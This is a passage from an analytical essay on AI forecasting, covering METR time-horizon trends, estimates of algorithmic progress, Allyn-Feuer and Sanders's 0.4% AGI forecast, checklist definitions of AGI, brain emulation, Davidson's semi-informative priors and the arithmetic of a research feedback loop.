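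METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold a year. Other estimates of the recent pace are slower. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same release, puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Another common figure, a doubling every four months, is eightfold a year. Over two years, growth of eightfold, tenfold or 17-fold a year would multiply the horizon by 64, 100 or nearly 300.

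Exponential growth in the horizons is consistent with linear growth in the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizon, which turns exponential growth into an approximately straight line.

### Why recent horizons are unreliable

METR's estimates for individual models have changed considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks and more than 50% longer on the new set. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because a model that completes nearly every task fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time.

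The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the chart with allowances for tasks that few people had attempted or finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, if it were as large as the spread between people, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

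Successive doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so a model could get from a horizon of three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, in early 2025. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore be due to the similar difficulty of these tasks, but that cannot explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

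METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgment.

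Records of actual work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these discredit extrapolations of METR's chart. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

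Naam is right about the level of the horizon. A 50% horizon of a few hours is far below METR's figure for Mythos Preview, presumably because real research tasks are messier than METR's. But OpenAI's agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that their horizon more than doubled in seven months. That growth is slower than METR's recent trend but still very fast. OpenAI's numbers are also its own estimates of its agents' success, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they give them.

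*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without one of the main additions, by making them answer immediately on 43 benchmarks. Without written working, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so one cannot simply divide one horizon by the other. Still, the retrained network seems to have improved at a steady, moderate rate, and much of the faster growth on METR's chart probably comes from letting models write out their working and use tools.

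### How much the methods have improved

A company can improve a model by using more computation or by using the same computation better. Researchers estimate the second effect, *algorithmic progress*, by asking how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of models and found that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates vary:

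| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to halve the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction for 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices of open models | 3-fold | 7½ months |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a guess in 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from the Capabilities Index | 6-fold | 4½ months |

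*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of these estimates and notes that they agree closely. But the full range is wide. Over ten years, a 2.1-fold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by about 1,700, and a sixfold gain multiplies it by about 60 million. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of model, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold.

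### A few large gains or many small ones

In 2013, Katja Grace, who later led the study of sudden jumps, compared progress on several computing problems, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote her conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over the years. Gundlach and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about language models.

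They started with a small modern model and removed one improvement at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the older design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold because the savings overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

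Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap with two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, a 2017 design that can relate all the tokens in a passage directly to one another. The other was a change in how to divide additional computation between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised using most of it for more parameters. With 100 times the computation, their rule gave a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found it better to increase both tenfold.

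At the scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer saved a factor of 352, the better balance 3.7 and everything else 2.6, or about 3,360 in all. Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to compare their contributions. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the total (ln 352 / ln 3,360), and the Transformer and the better balance together account for 88%.

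These numbers come from a very long extrapolation. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and they concede that better tuning of the LSTM could change the result. They did not test training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined old and new data with old and new model designs at small scale, and better data accounted for most of the improvement. But their old design was GPT-2, already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest design change. A small-scale test would also miss gains that appear only with more computation.

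*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence on computation with two formulas. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms, *A*, times the training computation, *T*. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 does not change capability, while raising *T* to 100 multiplies it by 100. Good methods may therefore sit unused until somebody can afford to run them at scale. The paper adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because computation was growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for other kinds of methods, so past dependence on scale is uncertain evidence of what would happen.

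On balance, the evidence points to a few large design changes, accompanied by a lot of smaller work on data, stability and speed. The evidence is strongest for pretraining up to 2023, because Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and agent software.

### New designs on a smooth curve

If the Transformer mattered so much, one might expect a sudden jump in 2017. The computation it saved was much smaller at first. Suppose that the loss above its lowest possible level is b × C^(−p) for the LSTM and c × C^(−q) for the Transformer, where *C* is computation and *q* is larger than *p*. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's saving, *f*, grows as

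f ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that computation grew 4.1-fold a year and the saving grew about 63% a year. These estimates imply that the saving scales with computation to the power of about 0.35, so ten times the computation roughly doubles the saving. A single invention could therefore produce steady progress for years as companies bought more computers.

This also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. A more recent design, the mixture of experts, runs only part of the network for each token, which makes it more efficient than an ordinary Transformer by a roughly constant factor of two. A series of increasingly large models of this kind shows exponential algorithmic progress when compared with the LSTM, but none when compared with the ordinary Transformer.

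A new design can also start out worse than the old one and overtake it later. Suppose that the old design gains six index points a year, and that a new one starts ten points behind but gains 14. It catches up after

10/(14 − 6) = 1.25 years

When a new design replaces an old one, the best available score starts to rise faster without jumping, and an observer who sees only that score cannot tell that the design has changed. The smooth progress of computer chips hid similar changes. An index that averages many benchmarks hides even more, because a new method may greatly improve results on a few kinds of problem and leave the rest unchanged.

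Reasoning models did cause a small jump. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. By the method AI Impacts used for older technologies, with the earlier trend of 8 points a year and the 0.23 years since that record, the discontinuity is

6.6/8 − 0.23 ≈ 0.6 years

That is about seven months, whereas AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. A smooth curve in the past is therefore weak evidence that the same design will stay in use, and someone can expect a new design without expecting a jump.

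### Whether more of the same is enough

People who think further retraining and additions will suffice can point out that one or the other has often overcome obstacles in the past. Models learned to follow instructions with extra training, and they made fewer mistakes in long calculations once they could write out their working or run code.

Others think some limits come from the design itself. A company normally fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model, unlike an employee, does not learn permanently from its work. It can keep notes in its context, but critics doubt that notes can replace learning. *Large language models are general but not that general*, on the site DeepLearning.AI, describes how companies, having used up most of the open web, often improve a model at a particular task by laboriously finding or making data for it. If that is the main source of progress,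 models are improving one task at a time and may not become general soon. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that further progress may depend on fundamentally new designs, because small refinements have added little.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes headlines in late 2024 that declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5's disappointing release in February 2025 seemed to confirm them. Anyone who took the headlines to mean that AI was about to stall was wrong. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, and 16 months later the record was 25 points higher. Progress sped up because companies had found something else to scale. The narrower claim that enlarging pretraining alone was bringing disappointing returns was more reasonable, because models without reasoning training improved much more slowly.

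Growth from that source could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can easily multiply a small expense by ten, but an expense that already takes up half the budget can grow only about as fast as the budget. METR's November results show no clear slowdown on tasks with checkable answers, though the forecast period has another year to run.

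Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, made a broader forecast of decline. They modelled AI's history as a stack of S-shaped curves, each rising to a ceiling until a breakthrough starts the next. They concluded that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. One such curve is

L(t) = A/(1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

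where *A* is the ceiling, *M* the year of fastest growth and *W* sets the pace. Long before *M*, this is almost the same as A × e^((t − M)/W). Doubling the ceiling and moving *M* later by 0.69 × W leaves that early part unchanged, so early data cannot reveal where the ceiling is. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its horizons. Jin and colleagues' data ended in 2023, before their estimated peak, and so included none of the slowdown they predicted. They also counted notable AI systems and research papers, which can level off while the systems themselves keep getting better.

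Models' weak results on tasks that need judgment are now better evidence for the sceptics than any past prediction of a stall. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the recent speed-up, may help least with such tasks because it is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. But a first test in which every attempt failed gives no rate of improvement, and we can't tell from it whether the models' design limits them or the next few rounds of training will supply the skill.

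## Forecasting AI by counting the missing parts

Language models may lack judgment altogether, or they may have a little and gain more with further training. A forecaster who thinks they lack it can add it to a list of missing parts, along with parts such as long-term memory or cheap robots. To turn the list into a forecast, the forecaster also needs a rule for combining the parts, and the choice of rule can affect the forecast as much as the list does.

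### Two ways to combine the parts

Suppose that every step on a list has to happen by a certain year. The chance that all of them do is

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Their product is the chance that every step succeeds, and it shrinks quickly as steps are added. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, and ten at 80% give about 11%. A forecaster has to be about 93% sure of each of the ten steps to get an even chance overall.

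The other calculation uses dates. If teams build the parts in parallel, the whole is ready when the slowest team finishes, as with the five-part machine described earlier. Suppose that ten teams each need ten years on average and are equally likely to finish in any month. The first success then comes after one year on average, the second 10/9 of a year later, and so on until the last team, which needs another ten years:

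10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29 years

If each team had to wait for the one before it to finish, the average would be 100 years. The product gives only the chance of meeting a single deadline. A technology can have a tiny chance of arriving by 2043 but a good chance of arriving by 2060.

### A forecast of 0.4%

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put it at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI.

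The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this *transformative AGI*. They took it to mean AI that is already working on a large scale by 2043 for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of computing, training and any robot body. A human-level AI that advised governments and wrote well-cited papers would not count if it cost too much to run.

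| Step | Chance by 2043, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
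| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The second step is on the list because people need 20 to 30 years to master complicated jobs, mostly by practising and correcting one mistake after another. Faster computers don't speed this up much. For example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in succession any faster than a human chef. If AI learned the same way and arrived in the 2030s, it would still be in training in 2043.

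The third step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. In 2023 a dollar paid for an hour of computing at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so matching a brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

They didn't assume that AI would need as much computing as a brain. They spread its possible needs evenly over ten bands, each about ten times the one before, starting at 10¹⁶ operations a second or less. They also gave computing a 98% chance of becoming at least ten times cheaper, 48% for a hundred times, 8% for a thousand and 2% for ten thousand. The lowest band needs the tenfold improvement to get below $25, the next needs the hundredfold one, and so on. The top six bands stay too expensive, so the chance is

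0.1 × (0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) ≈ 16%

Several combinations come to almost exactly $25. Counting them as successes would raise the result to about 25%, though they would leave no money for training or a robot.

The scale of the later steps is also daunting. If each robot lasted 20,000 working hours, factories would have to build 40 million robots a year to supply 800 billion hours of work annually.

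The authors concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and invite readers to substitute their own numbers. They also think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

Much of the pessimism comes from the definition. Without the conditions on cost, robots and mass production, the chance of achieving both of the first two steps is 24%, or about 9% after allowing for the five possible derailments. The 9% is rough because the authors estimated the derailments assuming that all the other conditions had been met.

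Surveys show the same sensitivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### The assumptions in late 2026

The 2043 deadline is still 16 years away, but events have already tested some of the assumptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as part of their evidence that something fundamental was missing from AI's algorithms. They listed 27 predictions about these cars that had proved too optimistic, and thought it far from obvious that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality by 2043.

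Now that Waymo runs driverless taxis, driving is much weaker evidence that AI lacks some basic ingredient. California's freeway ban shows that rare situations still cause trouble. The paper warned of this, but also said that commercial success this decade wouldn't be surprising.

They gave fast learning only a 40% chance, though they suggested it might work through simulated practice, recordings of people at work, or many copies practising in parallel. Reasoning models have improved so quickly on tasks with checkable answers that 40% now looks too low for such work. But the authors also doubted that anyone could quickly build training material for open-ended, poorly defined jobs, and METR's November results on judgment are consistent with that doubt.

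The August 2025 blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites an estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. Running a model takes at most about two operations per parameter for each token. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-4 would therefore use 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about 90 cents an hour at the paper's 2023 prices.

GPT-4 was nowhere near AGI, and its successors often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. But according to the post, it wasn't clear whether anyone had deployed a model larger than GPT-4 since, even though GPT-5 was far more capable. AI can evidently do a lot of useful work with much less computation than the paper's estimate for a brain, so the lower-compute bands probably deserve more weight. We still don't know how much computation the remaining abilities will take.

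If a reader raises the probabilities of the first three steps to 90%, 70% and 50%, the product rises only to about 3%. Even if all three steps were certain, the other seven would limit it to about 10%. Better software cannot overturn this forecast unless the later steps also change, though it could make some of them easier, for example by helping engineers design robots.

### Other routes and hidden obstacles

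The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects to this style of forecasting in *Technology Forecasting*. A forecaster has to ask whether any version of a technology could work, rather than look for one way it could fail, as a critic does. People flew without copying a bird's wing, and Thomas Edison needed only one good filament for his light bulb, however many others burned out. A forecaster who leaves out some of the possible routes will underestimate the chance of success.

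Gwern's example is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. A sceptic might give a 10% chance each to dying in a hospital, reaching the freezer within hours, the storage company surviving, and doctors eventually regrowing a healthy body. The sceptic then multiplies these to get one in 10,000, even though cryonics could succeed without all four. A person can die somewhere else, the freezers may stay cold if the company goes bankrupt, and there are good outcomes other than a regrown body.

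Alternative routes, like the Manhattan Project's two routes to a bomb, can make a long chain of steps much more likely to succeed. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of working, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6%. If each step also had a second, independent route that was just as likely to work, that chance would rise to about 17%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had read Gwern's essay and recommend it, reply that their steps are deliberately general. "We invent algorithms" covers any algorithm, so the 60% they give it already includes every route. The only specific technology they commit to is the silicon transistor. They put the chance of a replacement arriving in time at 0.3%, which they get by multiplying a 20% chance that somebody invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that factories can then scale it up. Six earlier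 improvements to the transistor took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

Gwern accepts step-by-step arguments where physical laws rule out the alternatives, or where every known method requires the same difficult step. The paper's argument about transistors comes fairly close to that standard. Its argument about robots doesn't, because AI that did only office work could still transform the economy. The paper tells readers who think robots are unnecessary to set the probability of that step to 100%, which raises the overall probability from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

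They also argue that forecasters overlook obstacles as well as routes. They compare developing a technology to crossing a foggy forest in which boulders block many of the paths. Finding only blocked paths doesn't show that no open one exists. But a path that looks clear may be blocked further on, and even an open one may take more than 20 years to walk. Experts have wrongly expected hydrogen cars, flying cars and Moon bases to arrive soon.

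This is a good reply when there is a deadline. Over centuries, people can try one route after another, and a single success is enough. Over 20 years they may have time for only a few attempts, and an unexpected obstacle on the best route could use up most of that time.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the chances of each step can also give the wrong answer when the steps have a common cause. Suppose that AGI is either easy to build, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 25% chance. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely gives each step 60%, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. But all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time if AGI is easy and almost never if it is hard, so the overall chance is about 30%.

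Using conditional probabilities correctly avoids the mistake. Once the first step has succeeded, the easy case looks more likely, and the second step's chance rises to about 80%. After two successes, the third step's chance is about 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do adjust for earlier successes. They assume a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now, but would also have more war and regulation because governments would be alarmed. It is hard to judge whether they adjusted enough, since nobody has seen a world in which the first four steps succeeded.

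The length of the list can also change the forecast, even when nothing about the technology has changed. If a forecaster splits a step with a 60% probability into three parts and gives each a reassuring 80%, the step's probability falls to 51%. With six such parts, it falls to 26%. People seem to judge a task to be harder when it is spelled out. The paper cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a later date for automating their own research than for automating all human tasks, which include AI research.

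Lists of missing parts also grow because new models reveal new gaps. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that AI lacks memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight, but acknowledges considerable uncertainty about what is missing. The post compares AI to computer graphics in the 1980s and 1990s, when each year's films looked impressive until the next year's made flaws such as cartoonish hair obvious. A forecaster who can list only the gaps visible today will probably predict too early a date.

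### A checklist with a zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten domains of mental ability, using a psychological theory of human intelligence that underlies most major intelligence tests. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The definition excludes robot bodies and cost.

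| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The models were released 29 months apart. At the same pace, the remaining 43 points would take 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But three domains did not improve, and long-term storage stayed at zero. If AGI has to wait for its slowest part, these scores can't be used to estimate a date. They are also outdated, because models have improved a good deal since GPT-5.

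*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that an AI with a total of 90 and a zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they advise reporting all ten scores. Multiplying the scores would penalize weakness too heavily, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

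A score of zero on an ability is a serious problem only if nothing else can make up for it. Companies partly make up for missing memory by giving models very long contexts, and for unreliable recall by letting them search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of information. They suggest the missing part might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's parameters as it works.

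Gwern's argument is a reason to be more cautious about calling any one mechanism indispensable. Models have since completed software tasks that take people many hours, mostly with fixed parameters, so the workaround already works for some tasks of that length. This doesn't show that the workaround would be enough for months in one job, where an employee learns things that nobody thought to write down.

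*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the checklist with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop one that a system fails. But the paper also distinguishes covering ten domains from coping with unfamiliar conditions, so an AI could score 100 and still struggle in a new job.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for a list of mental abilities, because a detailed computer model of a brain would reproduce its memory, judgment and other abilities together. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides the work into scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model on a computer. It describes all three steps as attainable through incremental progress by very roughly the middle of this century.

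Microscopes already show more than enough detail, so the difficulty in scanning is covering a whole brain quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

Translation has proved hard even for a very small brain. Scientists have long had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The OpenWorm team hoped to simulate the animal by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reported in 2023 that simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how that changes with experience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording the activity of living brains as a field of its own, alongside mapping and modelling,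 which is another case of a list growing as researchers learn more.

Whether simulation is within reach depends on how much detail the model needs. Two earlier studies cited by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at around 10¹⁵ operations a second, or somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the high end, multiplying the low figure by about 1,000 because real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones, and by another 100 because neurons also compute when they don't fire. At their 2023 prices, the low figure costs $2.50 an hour and 10²¹ costs $2.5 million an hour. Either the hardware has been cheap enough for years or it is very far off, and we will only learn which through progress in translation. The physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to include individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.

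Emulation is an alternative route to AGI, so it can only raise the overall probability. AI researchers have disagreed about how much it matters. In a survey, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at conferences on AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

The order in which the parts arrive would affect how much warning people get. If computing power came last, researchers would probably run small or slow emulations first, and outsiders could watch them improve as computers got cheaper. If translation came last, the scans and the computers would already exist, and one advance in modelling might quickly produce working minds.

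## Forecasting AI by counting attempts and cycles

A forecaster who distrusts lists of missing parts can count attempts instead. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI became a research field, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson asked when this person should expect AGI. Answering requires no opinion about missing parts such as memory, robots or judgment. Other forecasters count cycles of AI development and ask whether AI will shorten them.

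### Each year as a trial

Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His method gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. For AGI, that would have meant a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial chance, 1/N.

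We can picture this starting belief as *N* imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. After *n* real failures, there is one success in N + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n). The chance that *m* more trials all fail is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

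P(success within m trials) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until 2036, the year Davidson focused on. With an *N* of 300, the chance of AGI by then was 16/379, or 4.2%.

| First-trial chance | Within the first 100 years | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2036, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
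| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The last column uses 70 failures and ten remaining trials. Its figures are all lower than in 2020, even though AI improved greatly in those six years, because the method counts each year without AGI as a failure, regardless of progress. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method and offers the result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

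With an *N* of 300, the decades of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. A person who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 would therefore have had to believe from the start that developing it would probably take hundreds of years.

### Davidson's inputs

To choose *N*, Davidson compared AGI with other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he lowered the implied chance to a conservative estimate of 25% within a century, or an *N* of 300. AI Impacts had found that mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rarer, which suggested a yearly chance below 1/130. He also saw a reason not to go above 1/100, because the same method would then predict too many other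 inventions. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a yearly chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

Davidson then tried counting effort instead of years. In this version, a trial takes place whenever the total time that people have ever spent on AI research grows by 1%. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, while the number of AI papers suggested about 11%. A year of AI research then contains about two and a half times as many trials as a normal year:

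ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5

The 64 failed years count as about 159, and the next 16 as about 40. With an *N* of 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 40/498, or 8%.

He got about 15% when he counted a trial for every 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest model. He cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

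Davidson combined these versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036. The inputs were his own judgments, and he encouraged readers to replace them.

### The lamps before Edison's

A year of AI research in 2020 had a better chance of producing AGI than a year in 1957, because later researchers build on earlier work. Electric lighting shows how badly the assumption of a constant yearly chance can fit. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric lamp however many of them tried. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy produced electric light, but it was expensive and didn't last. An inventor patented an incandescent lamp about 40 years before Thomas Edison's, and others made dozens of designs before Edison's was cheap and durable enough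 for mass production. Anyone who counted failed years from Davy onwards would have treated decades with almost no chance of a practical lamp the same as a few years when one was nearly inevitable.

Edison's own search looked much more like Davidson's trials. He tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and the ones that worked would have worked whenever he tested them. A constant chance of success therefore reasonably describes a short search once only the last ingredient is missing. In 2020 nobody could say whether AI researchers had reached that stage.

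Davidson accepts that his assumption is unrealistic, but argues that it hardly affects the forecast. For example, with an *N* of 300, leaving out the hopeless early years by counting from 1966 instead of 1956 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

Davidson also tried requiring several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because early success becomes almost impossible, so more of the 25% has to fall in later decades. A version in which researchers must complete the steps in order behaved similarly. Both versions assume that we don't know how many achievements are still missing, and that there could be only one. The forecast would fall if we knew that several were missing.

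His last answer is that he could have spread the probability over future years directly, without mentioning trials. He thinks other reasonable ways of spreading it would change the result by less than a factor of two.

These answers are convincing for the imaginary isolated person, but everyone else can look at existing systems. Someone who recorded how long each new lamp burned would have predicted Edison's success better than someone who counted failures. Now that crude general AI systems exist, measuring their performance is probably also a better way to forecast AI than counting attempts.

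### When each cycle is shorter than the last

Extending an AI trend also assumes something about the pace of research, usually that people and computers will keep improving the systems at about the past rate. That assumption could fail if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. This *research feedback loop* can have dramatic effects on paper. Suppose that one development cycle takes 12 months, and that each new AI shortens the next cycle by a fifth. The total time for all the cycles, including the first, is

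12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

An unlimited number of cycles would fit into five years. If each cycle improves the AI by 20%, as in the earlier example, a tenfold improvement takes 13 cycles, or about 57 months instead of 13 years. A thousandfold improvement takes 38 cycles but only about three months longer.

Now suppose that training and experiments can never take less than three months, so the builders can complete at most four cycles a year. The tenfold improvement then takes about 65 months, a small delay. The thousandfold improvement takes about 140 months, or nearly 12 years. The minimum therefore affects a forecast of superhuman AI much more than a forecast of the next few models.

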